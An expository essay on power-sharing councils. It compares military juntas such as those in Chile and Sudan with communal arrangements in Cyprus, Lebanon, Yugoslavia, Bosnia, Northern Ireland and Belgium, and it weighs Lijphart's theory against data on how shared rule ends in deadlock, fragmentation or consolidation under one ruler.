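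The meeting began at about one in the morning. Pinochet had a document giving him emergency powers ready for the others to sign, and he spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused twice. Rodolfo Stange, who now headed the police, also refused, as did General Humberto Gordon, who held the army's seat on the junta because Pinochet was no longer a member.

The report carries a warning that analysts had not fully evaluated it, but Matthei made his statement to the press. Pinochet also faced other pressures. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that published the American documents, reports that US officials warned the regime not to cancel the vote, and that the police had already disobeyed an order that might have led to street clashes. Gordon belonged to Pinochet's own service, so the division between services cannot explain his refusal. But Pinochet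 wanted his colleagues' signatures even though he already commanded the largest force in Chile. Without them he would have had to send the army out alone, against the result of a vote and possibly against the other services. He accepted defeat and handed over the presidency in March 1990.

### Sudan's two armies

Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan for thirty years, built up a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), partly to protect himself from his own army. The RSF answered to Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. In April 2019, after months of protests, Hemedti and the army's generals overthrew Bashir.

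That August the officers agreed to share a Sovereignty Council with the civilian opposition. It had five officers, five civilians and a sixth civilian acceptable to both sides. The army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, took the chair, with Hemedti as his deputy. Without consensus, decisions needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, so either side could block the other. But only the officers had troops, and in October 2021, as the date approached for a civilian to take over the chair, Burhan dissolved the council and soldiers arrested the civilian prime minister.

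Hemedti supported the coup and kept his post on a new council, though he later called the coup a mistake. The two generals then fell out over a plan to return to civilian rule and merge their forces. The army wanted to absorb the RSF within about two years, while Hemedti wanted ten. They also disagreed about who would command the RSF in the meantime. Both had large forces in Khartoum, the capital, where fighting broke out on 15 April 2023.

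The army recaptured Khartoum in 2025, and the RSF set up a rival government in the west with Hemedti as head of its own presidential council. Burhan still chairs the Sovereignty Council he formed after the 2021 coup, so power has consolidated on one side while the country as a whole has fragmented. In October 2026 the RSF held most of Darfur, and Burhan ruled out any talks, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). A ceasefire effort had failed that spring, while people in El Obeid, in central Sudan, endured drone strikes and water shortages under what allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline April-June 2026* (2026) calls siege-like conditions.

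A former member of Sudan's ruling council accuses Burhan of using the war to stay in power (The National, *Sudan's Al Burhan using war to stay in power*, 2026). On 28 November 2026, Sputnik Arabic, a Russian state outlet, reported Burhan's claim that neighbouring countries were supporting RSF attacks.

### The trial of Riek Machar

South Sudan's President Salva Kiir and his rival Riek Machar have shared power several times. Kiir dismissed Machar as vice-president in 2013, and a civil war began that December. Machar returned to the capital, Juba, under a peace agreement in 2016, but within months their soldiers were fighting in the city and he fled. A second agreement, in 2018, made Machar first vice-president, alongside four other vice-presidents from various groups. It called for collegial decisions, though Kiir outranked the others as head of state and commander-in-chief. The six took office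 together in February 2020.

The agreement also called for a united army, but the two sides completed only part of the merger. Machar's following shrank as some of his commanders defected. His remaining troops were mostly far from Juba, where he lived within reach of Kiir's soldiers.

In March 2025 a militia from Machar's ethnic group, the Nuer, overran an army garrison at Nasir in the north-east. The government accused Machar of being behind the attack and put him under house arrest. Uganda had already sent troops to help Kiir secure the capital. Kiir suspended Machar from office that September, and a special court began trying him and seven others. The charges include murder, treason, terrorism and crimes against humanity, and all eight deny them, according to Nibramich (2026), in *South Sudan*.

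By late October 2026 the court had held 125 hearings, and Machar had testified three times and called the case a political trial (allAfrica, *Sud-Soudan*, 2026). The court postponed one session in September for security reasons (Eye Radio, *Riek Machar trial adjourned to September 23 over security concerns*, 2026). In early December the presiding judge warned the security agencies not to keep the public out after the defence complained of intimidation (Diarra, *South Sudan Judge Warns Security Forces*, 2026).

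Whether or not Machar ordered the attack, his troops did not protect his place in government. They were strong enough to make him look dangerous but too far away to prevent his arrest. They did make the arrest more damaging to the country, because fighting between government troops and his supporters spread afterwards.

### Yemen's council and its two patrons

Yemen's president, Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi, handed his powers to an eight-member Presidential Leadership Council in April 2022, under pressure from Saudi Arabia. The council was meant to unite the opponents of the Houthis, the movement that controls the capital, Sanaa. Its chairman, Rashad al-Alimi, had no significant force of his own, but several other members did. Aidarous al-Zubaidi led the Southern Transitional Council, which wanted independence for the south. Tareq Saleh commanded troops on the Red Sea coast, and Abdulrahman al-Mahrami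 led the Giants Brigades. The United Arab Emirates had armed and funded all three forces, while other members relied on Saudi Arabia.

The council held together for more than three years, though its members' forces never merged into one army. In early December 2025 Zubaidi's troops took over most of Hadramawt and Mahra, two eastern provinces next to Saudi Arabia and Oman. On 30 December Saudi aircraft bombed what Riyadh described as a shipment of Emirati weapons for Zubaidi's forces at the port of Mukalla. Alimi ordered Emirati troops to leave the country. Four of the eight members, including Zubaidi, rejected his orders as unilateral, splitting the council evenly. The Emirates nevertheless said they would withdraw their remaining forces.

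Saudi Arabia ended the deadlock by force. In the first days of January 2026, Saudi air strikes helped troops loyal to Alimi retake both provinces. On 7 January the council expelled Zubaidi and accused him of treason, and he fled to the Emirates. Members of his organisation who were in Riyadh announced its dissolution, but others abroad rejected it. A week later the council removed another of the four dissenters, Faraj al-Bahsani, and filled both seats.

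The council survived with eight members, but only after Saudi Arabia had acted as an outside enforcer. Saudi Arabia did not restore a balance between the members, since those who stayed now depended much more on a single patron. Earlier, when two patrons backed different members, neither patron could dominate the council, but their rivalry also gave the members the means to fight each other.

### Haiti's council without soldiers

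Haiti's Transitional Presidential Council took office in April 2024, when armed gangs controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Its seven voting members and two observers came from parties, business and civil society, and none commanded troops. Four members soon tried to impose their choice of council president and prime minister. After the others protested, the council settled the dispute by agreeing to rotate the presidency and to require five votes instead of four for major decisions. Members with their own troops might have fought over it.

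Because it had no forces, the council also could not defeat the gangs, and it relied on the police and on foreign help. Haiti's anti-corruption agency accused three members of demanding a bribe from the head of a state bank, but they denied it and kept their seats. In January 2026 a majority of the voting members tried to dismiss the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé. The United States opposed the move, imposed visa restrictions on several members and sent warships to the bay of Port-au-Prince, and the dismissal never took effect. No member had made himself ruler by the time the council's mandate ended on 7 February, but the members could not choose who would govern next. The council handed power to Fils-Aimé, who then governed without a council or a president.

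### When separate forces protect sharing

| Council | Who had troops | How long members shared power | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | All four members | 1973–1990 | Defeat in a plebiscite and a lawful handover |
| Argentina | All three members | 1976–1982 | Navy and air force left the government |
| South Sudan | Mainly Kiir and Machar | 2020–2025 | Machar's arrest |
| Yemen | Several of eight members | 2022–2025 | One member's offensive |
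| Sudan | The officers, not the civilians | 2019–2021 with civilians, to 2023 between the two generals | A coup, then war |
| Haiti | None | 2024–2026 | End of the mandate |

Both juntas lasted longer than the other councils, although their members had plenty of weapons. What theorists call enforcement by coercion worked best where the forces belonged to one state and did different jobs. The same treasury paid all of Chile's services. The navy could not easily occupy Santiago, and the army could not run a fleet, so neither had much to gain by destroying the other. In Sudan, both forces were land forces based in the same city, and each could hope to win by striking first. Hemedti also had his own income from gold, so cutting off his pay would not have disarmed him. In this he was more like Caesar, who raised legions at his own expense, than like Merino or Leigh.

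Foreign patrons made the danger worse in Yemen because they could arm individual members without the other members' consent. In Chile, the main outside power pressed the whole regime to respect the vote and did not arm one commander against another.

Equal strength between the services seems to have mattered less. The army was by far the largest service in both Argentina and Chile, yet the smaller ones restrained it for years. They could do this without being able to defeat it, as long as they made acting without them too risky or embarrassing. But this protection had limits, as Leigh found when the army surrounded his bases and the other commanders sided with Pinochet.

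These are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways. Sudan, South Sudan and Yemen had been through civil wars before their councils began, and two of the councils were meant to manage a war that was still going on or had only just stopped. Such countries might have returned to fighting under any constitution. Chile's officers had spent decades in a professional military that seldom intervened in politics, which may explain their restraint better than the balance between the services does. Argentina's officers had no such tradition, and their services had fought each other thirteen years before they formed a junta.

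A plan to merge the forces can cause a war. Peace agreements usually call for a single army, because rival armies can restart the fighting. But a merger takes away the weaker side's protection before that side knows whether its rival will keep the agreement. Hemedti had more reason to fight when the army wanted to absorb the RSF within two years than when he could expect to keep it for another ten. Chile's commanders did not face this problem, because nobody asked the navy or the air force to become part of the army.

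## Power-sharing between communities, from Cyprus to Belgium

In some divided countries, ethnic, religious or language communities each fill a share of the highest offices. Cyprus, Lebanon and Yugoslavia all governed themselves this way, and in all three the arrangement ended in war between the communities. Belgium has had no such violence, although it once went 541 days without a full government. No member of these shared governments became sole ruler of the whole country.

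### Lijphart's four rules

Arend Lijphart grew up in the Netherlands, where Catholics, Protestants, socialists and liberals each had their own parties, unions and newspapers. In 1917 their leaders settled two old disputes with a single deal that gave religious schools the same state funding as public ones and gave all men the vote under proportional representation. The groups then kept negotiating for half a century without serious violence, though the socialists didn't join a cabinet until 1939.

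Lijphart called this kind of government consociational democracy. Wolff and Cordell list its four features in *Power sharing*. Leaders of all the main communities govern together in a grand coalition. Each community runs its own cultural affairs, such as schooling. The communities share seats and public jobs in proportion to their size, and each can veto decisions that threaten it. Lijphart first set out the Dutch case in a 1968 book, when the system was already fading. His *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000* (2002) dates the end of its full form to about 1967.

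Lijphart thought others had come up with the idea of power-sharing before him. In 1965 the economist Arthur Lewis, who had advised governments in West Africa and watched democracy collapse there, recommended broad coalitions, proportional elections and autonomy for ethnic groups, without citing any country that had tried them. Politicians had also repeatedly arrived at the same design independently. In *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, Lijphart (1998) lists eleven countries that adopted it between 1840 and 1994, mostly under threat of violence, and says that only South Africa's leaders were copying an earlier example. When Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives agreed in 1958 to take turns in the presidency, they knew nothing of the Dutch or Lebanese settlements.

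### Why a community is harder to remove than a colleague

When Stalin drove Zinoviev off the Politburo, he could give the seat to a supporter. A president of Cyprus would have gained much less by removing his Turkish vice-president, because the law reserved the post for a Turkish Cypriot. About 100,000 Turkish Cypriots would still have wanted somebody to hold it, and the president would have had to subdue all of them to rule alone.

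Power-sharing between communities makes it harder for one person to take control but easier for the country to break up. A community may have its own territory, police and friendly neighbouring state, so it can leave and take part of the country with it, whereas an expelled politician usually has nowhere to go. Compromise also becomes riskier, because a community's leader has to worry about rivals within the community who will call any concession a betrayal, as well as about the colleague who gains from it, as a Politburo member did.

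### Cyprus: three years of vetoes

Britain, Greece and Turkey drew up the main terms of Cyprus's constitution in 1959, and the Cypriots had little say. About 77 per cent of the population was Greek and 18 per cent Turkish. Greek Cypriots elected the president, Archbishop Makarios, and Turkish Cypriots elected the vice-president, Fazıl Küçük. Either could veto cabinet decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. The cabinet had seven Greek and three Turkish ministers, and Turkish Cypriots were to have 30 per cent of civil service jobs and 40 per cent of the army.

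In parliament, laws on taxes, elections and town government needed a majority among the Greek deputies and another among the Turkish ones. Eight of the fifteen Turkish deputies could therefore block a tax that the other 42 members wanted. Makarios had been slow to fill the civil service quota and to set up the separate Turkish municipalities that the constitution required in the five main towns. In 1961 the Turkish deputies refused to renew the tax laws until he did, and the republic had to manage without a national income tax. The same year, Küçük vetoed a plan for an army with mixed units because he wanted separate ones. Makarios then decided to have no army, and both communities trained militias in secret.

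Cyprus's existing law on municipalities expired at the end of 1962. Greek Cypriot ministers tried to put appointed boards in charge of the towns, while the Turkish Cypriots' own assembly passed a law to keep the Turkish municipalities. In April 1963 the constitutional court, which had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a German president, struck down both measures. Neither side obeyed the rulings, and the court's president soon resigned.

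On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments, which would have abolished both vetoes and the separate majorities. Turkey rejected them, and fighting broke out in Nicosia on 21 December. The Turkish Cypriot ministers left the government. Turkish Cypriots say that Greek Cypriots forced them out, while Greek Cypriots say the ministers walked out. Many Turkish Cypriots moved into armed enclaves, and Makarios went on governing with Greek Cypriot ministers alone. In 1974 Greece's military rulers backed a coup against him, and Turkey invaded and occupied the north. The island has been divided since.

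Makarios gained sole control of the presidency but no longer governed the whole country. The vetoes were probably not the only cause of the collapse, since many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition. The constitution also had no neutral enforcer. Two of the three states that guaranteed it sided with different communities, much as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates later backed different members of Yemen's council.

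### Lebanon: from a pact to an empty presidency

In 1943, as Lebanon became independent of France, its Christian and Muslim leaders made an unwritten agreement that the president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim. By custom, the speaker of parliament is a Shia Muslim. Christians got six seats in parliament for every five Muslim seats, because Christians slightly outnumbered Muslims in a 1932 census. The president and prime minister were never quite equals, since the president could choose and dismiss the prime minister.

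Muslims soon outnumbered Christians, but no government dared to hold another census. Palestinian armed groups added to the strain, because many Muslims supported them and most Maronite leaders wanted to expel them. War began in April 1975, and the army broke up along religious lines the following year. The war lasted fifteen years and killed about 150,000 people. When the president's term ended in 1988 without a successor, he appointed the army commander, Michel Aoun, to head a military government. The sitting Muslim prime minister refused to step aside, so the country had two governments.

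In October 1989 Lebanese deputies met at Taif in Saudi Arabia and agreed to split parliament equally between Christians and Muslims and to move most of the president's power to the cabinet. Since then, if the cabinet cannot reach a consensus, major decisions have needed the support of two-thirds of the ministers, so any bloc with more than a third of the posts can block them. Aoun rejected the agreement, and Syrian troops drove him out a year later. Syria dominated Lebanese politics until it withdrew in 2005.

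After Syria left, Lebanon's presidency fell vacant three times. Parliament elects the president, and by the prevailing reading of the rules two-thirds of its 128 members must be present, so 43 can prevent a vote by staying away. The vacancies usually lasted because Hezbollah, the Shia movement that had kept its own army, could not agree with its opponents. The most recent vacancy began on 31 October 2022. By June 2023 parliament had failed twelve times to choose a president, and the speaker then called no session for a year and a half. A caretaker cabinet with limited powers ran the country through an economic collapse.

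On 9 January 2025 parliament elected Joseph Aoun, another army commander and no relation of Michel. Hezbollah had just lost much of its strength in a war with Israel, its ally Bashar al-Assad had been overthrown in Syria, and foreign governments were pressing for a vote. The shift in power outside parliament therefore did more to end the deadlock than any of parliament's rules.

All four of Lebanon's presidents since 1998 had commanded the army, yet none became a dictator. The presidency had too little power after 1989, and the army, which drew soldiers from every community, might have split again if a president had used it against the other communities.

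### Yugoslavia: four votes out of eight

Josip Broz Tito dominated Communist Yugoslavia until he died in May 1980. A collective presidency then took over as head of state and commander of the armed forces. It had one member from each of the six republics and one from each of Serbia's two provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina, and the head of the Communist party held a ninth seat until 1988. The chair rotated every year. No community could dominate the presidency as long as the eight republics and provinces chose their members independently.

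Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's leader, never sat on Yugoslavia's eight-member presidency. In 1988 and early 1989 his supporters held mass rallies that forced out the leaders of Vojvodina and Montenegro, and Serbia stripped Kosovo of most of its autonomy. With allies in charge in all three places as well as Serbia, he could influence four members. Much as Stalin had, he gained control over who filled the seats. But the other four seats belonged to Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Macedonia, whose governments he could not replace.

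A decision required five votes, so four members could block a proposal but could not pass one. In March 1991 the generals asked the presidency to declare a state of emergency and let them disarm the republics' own forces. Milošević's allies hoped to get a fifth vote from Bosnia's member, Bogić Bogićević, who was a Serb. He voted against, and the proposal failed. Serbia's member, Borisav Jović, resigned as chair, which gave the army a chance to act alone. The generals hesitated to do so without legal orders, and Jović returned within a week.

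On 15 May Stipe Mesić of Croatia was due to become chair. The vote was normally a formality, but he got only four votes, and Yugoslavia had no head of state for six weeks. By the time European mediators had secured his election, Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence and fighting had begun. In October Milošević's four allies, who by then represented only part of the country, started meeting without the others and claimed the powers of the whole presidency.

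Yugoslavia's collective presidency had worked for eleven years. Its eight members could tie, but a ninth vote would hardly have saved the country. Slovenia and Croatia would not have stayed under a state of emergency imposed by a five-to-four vote, and Milošević would not have accepted defeat by the same margin. Foreign debt and the collapse of Communist rule had also removed much of what held the republics together. Czechoslovakia, another country on Lijphart's list, split up around the same time without any fighting.

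### Bosnia and its High Representative

The worst of the Yugoslav wars was fought in Bosnia. The Dayton peace agreement of 1995 kept it as one country, made up of Republika Srpska, which is mainly Serb, and a Federation of Bosniaks and Croats. The presidency has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, who rotate as chair every eight months. Two members can outvote the third, but the outvoted member can declare that the decision harms a vital interest of his territory, and two-thirds of the relevant representatives there can then cancel it.

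Foreign governments also appoint a High Representative to oversee the agreement. Since 1997 this official has been able to impose laws and remove politicians from office, under what Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) calls the "Bonn powers". High Representatives have dismissed two Croat members of the presidency, Ante Jelavić in 2001 for trying to set up a separate Croat government, and Dragan Čović in 2005 when he faced corruption charges.

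Bosnians elected a new presidency on 4 October 2026. Denis Bećirović kept the Bosniak seat. With more than 90 per cent of the votes counted, he had about 38 per cent and his nearest rival 34 (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bosna Hersek'te Becirovic, Filipovic ve Cvijanovic seçim zaferini ilan etti*, 2026). Željka Cvijanović kept the Serb seat, and Darijana Filipović won the Croat one. Turnout was 42 per cent, the lowest yet recorded, according to Jerković's *Bosna i Hercegovina nakon izbora* (2026). RFE/RL's *Nationalist Parties, Dodik Dominate Bosnian Election Amid Low Turnout* reports that Milorad Dodik, the former leader of Republika Srpska, declared victory for his party there.

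The states that supervise Bosnia have also been deadlocked. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, announced his resignation in May 2026, and they missed their 14 July deadline for agreeing on a successor. According to BiEPAG's *Has the International Community Forgotten Bosnia and Herzegovina?* (2026), the United States and Italy backed an Italian diplomat whom France and other European countries considered too close to Washington. Louis Crishock, Schmidt's American deputy, has run the office since 1 July (Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026)). On 2 December he said that consultations were continuing and that he would use the full powers of the post until they ended (Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026)). The other two presidency members met the supervising states without Cvijanović. Republika Srpska's parliament wants foreign judges to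 leave Bosnia's constitutional court, and Crishock replied that this would require a constitutional amendment.

Some Bosnian parties oppose the Office of the High Representative (OHR), others would move it to Brussels and others support it (Katić, *Ukidanje, selidba ili podrška?*). The official plan is to close it once Bosnia has met a list of goals and conditions known as "5+2", which include settling who owns state property. Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, has proposed appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a fixed deadline (Klix.ba, *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR*, 2026).

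The argument for closing the office is that nobody elected the High Representative, and BiEPAG notes that many Bosnians regard the post as neocolonial. The office may also let local politicians avoid hard compromises, since the High Representative can impose a result. But if it closed, the vetoes would remain and no one could override them. Bosnia would then be more likely to face paralysis or an attempt by Republika Srpska to secede than a takeover by one member of the presidency.

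### Northern Ireland's joint First Ministers

In Northern Ireland, unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom and nationalists want to join the Republic of Ireland. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers despite their titles, and in practice one has come from each side. If either resigns, the other loses office too, so neither can take over by forcing the other out. Either can, however, bring down the government by resigning.

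The pair first took office in December 1999. There were four long periods without them by February 2024:

| Period | What brought down the government | Length |
|---|---|---|
| February–May 2000 | Dispute over disarming the IRA, a nationalist paramilitary group | 3½ months |
| October 2002–May 2007 | Allegations of an IRA spy ring in government | 4 years 7 months |
| January 2017–January 2020 | Nationalist minister resigned during a scandal over heating subsidies | 3 years |
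| February 2022–February 2024 | Unionist minister resigned over trade rules after Brexit | 2 years |

Together these gaps come to almost ten of the first 24 years. Formal suspensions under British law, including two one-day suspensions in 2001, account for a little under five of those years. After 2017 there was no formal suspension, but a large party refused to fill its half of the joint office.

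None of these collapses restarted the violence that had killed about 3,500 people since the late 1960s. The IRA had declared a ceasefire before the agreement and finished disarming in 2005. Britain also kept paying for schools and hospitals, which were run at first by ministers from London and later mostly by local civil servants. This made deadlock bearable and perhaps more tempting. Politicians in an independent state would have risked far more by walking out.

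### Belgium without an outside enforcer

About 60 per cent of Belgians speak Dutch, most of the rest speak French, and there is a small German-speaking community. Since 1970 the constitution has required equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister. Some laws need a majority in each language group as well as two-thirds of parliament. Three-quarters of the members from one language group can also have a bill suspended for thirty days by declaring that it would seriously damage relations between the communities. The cabinet, in which neither group can outvote the other, uses that time to look for a solution.

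Lijphart (2012) uses Belgium and Switzerland as his two models of consensus democracy. Belgium has a prime minister, so its executive is not strictly collegial, but neither language community has legal authority over the other. Coalitions always include both communities, though Catholics, socialists and liberals have seldom all governed together. A party can therefore lose an election and go into opposition without shutting its whole language community out of power.

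Power-sharing has made Belgian governments slow to form. After the election of June 2010, the parties took until December 2011 to agree on a full cabinet. Meanwhile, a caretaker government stayed in office and the regional governments kept working. Successive reforms have moved many powers to the regions and language communities, leaving the two sides less to fight over at the federal level. Some Flemish nationalists would like this process to end in independence, and one of their leaders, Bart De Wever, became prime minister in February 2025.

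Belgium fits the theory poorly because it has a majority community. Lijphart considers the absence of a majority one of the two most important conditions for success, along with rough economic equality between the groups. Cyprus also had a majority and failed, but a group with three-fifths of the population has more reason to bargain than one with almost four-fifths. Belgium's communities also had no militias or rival foreign protectors. Brussels is another reason for both sides to stay together, since it is a mostly French-speaking city surrounded by Flanders and neither side could easily keep it if the country split.

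### Does sharing power keep communities apart?

Donald Horowitz, an American political scientist, argues that Lijphart's model preserves the divisions it is meant to manage. If a seat is reserved for Serbs and only Serbs vote for it, the easiest way to beat a Serb rival is to accuse him of conceding too much to other communities. Horowitz prefers "vote pooling", election rules that make candidates depend on support from other communities. For instance, voters might rank the candidates, so that a moderate could win on second choices from outside his own group. Charvát (2018), in *Konsociační demokracie a její alternativy v plurálních společnostech*, traces a rival school, centripetalism, to criticism of Lijphart.

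Bosnia offers some support for Horowitz. Jerković asks how divided Bosnians really are, and how much a political system that depends on their divisions keeps them divided. But votes from outside a community can cause resentment. Filipović's predecessor, Željko Komšić, won the Croat seat four times, largely with Bosniak votes, and the main Croat party complained that Croats had no representative of their own. Fiji adopted ranked voting in 1997, partly on Horowitz's advice. Three years later, armed men took the country's first prime minister of Indian descent hostage and overthrew his government. Fiji was not a clean test of Horowitz's advice, because its constitution also required a broad cabinet.

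Lijphart replies that these countries had no better option. He calls power-sharing the most rational choice for leaders who face civil strife, and cites as evidence that it has been invented repeatedly. The usual alternative was for the largest group to govern alone. Unionists did so in Northern Ireland, which kept the peace for four decades before violence broke out. Lijphart adds that the same approach failed to prevent pervasive violence in Sri Lanka.

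Simply counting failures is a poor way to judge power-sharing. Leaders tend to adopt it when war is already close, so a war afterwards does not show that power-sharing caused it. For the same reason, leaders can choose an arrangement rationally and still see it fail. Frightened politicians have repeatedly invented power-sharing, which shows that the design appeals to them but is little evidence of how long it will last.

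Lijphart's case for power-sharing is weaker on vetoes. *Lijphart democracy in plural societies*, adambrown.info's reading notes on his 1977 book, reports that he did not expect vetoes to cause paralysis. He thought each group would make occasional concessions to preserve a system that kept the peace. Dutch and Belgian politicians have mostly behaved this way, but those in Cyprus did not, perhaps because both sides could imagine a better outcome outside the system. Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, concluded that the theoretical objections to the model carry considerable weight. Lijphart concedes that he never managed to define his key concepts very precisely, which makes it hard to predict where the model should work.

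The Dutch experience counts against the strongest version of Horowitz's objection, since the blocs dissolved after fifty years of sharing power. In Belgium, however, power-sharing between language groups grew stronger. Lijphart suggests that countries need it for longer when the divisions are ethnic or linguistic than when they are religious or ideological. People can stop going to church more easily than they can change their first language. This is plausible for Western Europe but fits Lebanon badly, because religion there determines a person's community whether or not they believe.

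### Where single rule did appear

Among these cases, deadlock and fragmentation are much more common than single rule. Cyprus and Yugoslavia broke apart, and Lebanon did so for fifteen years and later had long presidential vacancies. Northern Ireland and Belgium have had repeated deadlocks, and Bosnia has avoided worse ones partly because an outsider could impose decisions. These well-known cases are not a representative sample, and statistical studies provide a broader test. But the pattern makes sense, because a leader who captures a shared government cannot make the other communities obey it.

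Single rule has been easier to establish within one community than across several. Milošević could not govern Yugoslavia but dominated Serbia until 2000. Rauf Denktaş led the Turkish Cypriots from 1973 to 2005, and Dodik has been the strongest politician in Republika Srpska since 2006. Guaranteed seats may even help such leaders, who can present themselves as their people's only defence against the other communities.

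The closest thing to a single ruler over all the communities has come from abroad. For fifteen years after Lebanon's civil war, Syria had a decisive say in who governed the country. Bosnia's High Representative can overrule and dismiss members of the presidency, so the post is in practice superior to theirs. An outsider with enough power to break every deadlock can also govern, which leaves the communities dependent on its restraint.

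## What lasting councils share, in these cases and in larger datasets

Ten of the 23 shared governments in this table ended with one person holding power. The durations include only the years in which members shared power in practice.

| Council | Members and term | Who controlled troops | How a member could lose the seat | Outside enforcer | Shared power for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
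| Roman consuls | 2, one year | Each led an army that the Senate supplied | Yearly replacement | Senate and assemblies | About 307 years | Consolidation |
| Roman triumvirs, 43 BC | 3, five years | Each member | Force | None | 12 years | Consolidation |
| Four Roman emperors | 4, no fixed term | Each member | No rule | None | About 13 years | Civil war, then consolidation |
| Spartan kings | 2, life | King on campaign, with ephors watching | Trial | Ephors | About 500 years | Consolidation |
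| Venetian doge and councillors | 7, doge for life | The republic's councils | Order of the Council of Ten | Great Council and Council of Ten | Over 500 years | Dissolution under foreign threat |
| Florentine Signoria | 9, two months | Hired captains | Replacement every two months | Emergency commissions, later under Medici control | About 150 years | Consolidation by an outsider |
| San Marino's captains | 2, six months | No significant army | Replacement every six months | Parliament and a court | Since 1243 | Survival, with one-party rule 1923–43 |
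| French Directory | 5, five years | Generals outside the council | Trial | The two chambers | 22 months | Purge, then consolidation by an outsider |
| Swiss Federal Council | 7, four years | No commander-in-chief in peacetime | Defeat at re-election | Parliament | Since 1848 | Survival |
| Uruguay, 1919–33 | 9 beside a president, six years | The president | Impeachment | Parliament | 14 years | Consolidation by the president |
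| Uruguay, 1952–67 | 9, four years | Whole council | Impeachment | Parliament and voters | 15 years | Lawful abolition |
| Soviet Politburo from 1924 | 7, no fixed term | Trotsky until 1925 | Party vote | Central Committee, which Stalin packed | About 5 years | Consolidation |
| Soviet Presidium from 1953 | 11 in 1957, no fixed term | Army and police chiefs | Party vote or arrest | Central Committee | About 4 years | Consolidation until 1964 |
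| Chinese Standing Committee from 1989 | 5 to 9, about ten years by custom | Chairman of the military commission | Age limit or purge | Retired leaders, informally | 29 years at most | Consolidation |
| Argentine junta | 3, up to three years | Each member | Three-year limit | None | 6 years | Two services left, later elections |
| Chilean junta | 4, no fixed term | Each member | Agreement of all the others | Constitutional court in the 1980s | 16½ years | Lawful handover |
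| Sudan's first Sovereignty Council | 11, transitional | The officers | Arrest | None | 2 years | Coup, then fragmentation |
| Yemen's Leadership Council | 8, no fixed term | Several members | Expulsion by colleagues | Saudi Arabia | Over 3 years | Survival under one patron |
| Haiti's Transitional Council | 9, under two years | No member | No effective means | United States | Under 2 years | Mandate expired |
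| Cyprus | 2, five years | Rival militias | Election | Court that both sides ignored | 3 years | Fragmentation |
| Yugoslav presidency | 8, yearly chair | Federal army and republics | Replacement by the home republic | None | 11 years | Fragmentation |
| Bosnian presidency | 3, four years | Separate armies, later merged | Dismissal by the High Representative | High Representative | Since 1996 | Survival with vetoes |
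| Northern Ireland's First Ministers | 2, one assembly term | Britain | Either one's resignation removes both | Britain | Since 1999, with gaps | Survival with repeated deadlock |

The table leaves out Lebanon, Belgium and South Sudan, because one person there outranked the others or headed the government.

### Patterns and exceptions

Six of these councils lasted more than a century: Rome's consuls and the councils of Sparta, Venice, Florence, San Marino and Switzerland. For most of that time, each answered to a body that its members did not control. The Soviet and French councils also answered to such a body on paper, but it did not preserve them, because Stalin packed the Soviet one and the French one had no troops. In Chile, the junta's members shared lawmaking for years even though no court could yet overrule them.

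Most councils whose members commanded their own troops were short-lived. The Roman consuls, whose armies depended on the Senate, lasted longest, followed by Chile's junta. But Haiti's council did not last either, even though its members had no troops.

In several cases the leading man gained control over who filled the other seats before he ruled alone. Cosimo de' Medici did this by controlling which names went into the purses from which officeholders were drawn, Stalin through party appointments, and Cleomenes III by giving his brother the second throne. Bonaparte in France and Terra in Uruguay instead used soldiers to remove the whole council.

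The long-lived councils show no clear pattern in length of term or size. Their terms ranged from two months to life, and they had two, seven or nine members.

### Why these cases are a poor sample

These are mostly cases that people remember for a spectacular collapse or a remarkable survival. A council that a state quietly replaced, like the Achaean league's pair of magistrates, gets little attention beyond a brief mention in Hamilton. Ten out of 23 is therefore not an estimate of how often councils give way to one ruler.

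The surviving councils also govern unusual places. San Marino is tiny, Switzerland is neutral, and outside powers can step in when Bosnia or Northern Ireland is deadlocked. Rome's consulship is the only one of the six long-lived councils that governed a large empire, and it broke down after the empire had grown.

The 23 cases also cannot separate causes that tend to occur together, as Switzerland's advantages did. Cause and effect may run the other way, too. Colleagues of roughly equal strength can insist on vetoes and regular meetings, and they may keep sharing power because of that equality, whatever the rules are.

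Larger datasets help with the small number of cases but also have gaps. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded every breakdown of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010, in a dataset of 4,587 country-years. They included only countries with more than a million people, so San Marino is missing.

### Who removes dictators

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. He excluded natural deaths and constitutional exits such as elections, leaving 316 leaders, and could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed the remaining 16.

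Svolik counts any forced removal of a leader by insiders as a coup, even if soldiers play no part. He includes Khrushchev's fall in 1964, although Khrushchev's colleagues removed him through the party's own committees. The line between a coup and a lawful vote is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

The counts show that a dictator usually has more to fear from his colleagues than from the public. This is evidence against the idea that nobody can stop a leader once he has risen above the rest. Svolik thinks a leader who starts as first among equals can become too powerful for anyone to stop. He expects this to be rare, but to happen in all kinds of dictatorship.

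The counts are much weaker evidence about councils of equals, because everyone in the sample already held the top post. Removing a dictator also may not restore power-sharing. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali overthrew Tunisia's president in 1987 and then ruled until 2011. The 68 per cent is a share of only the leaders who were forced out, so it excludes Stalin, who escaped his colleagues' control and died in office.

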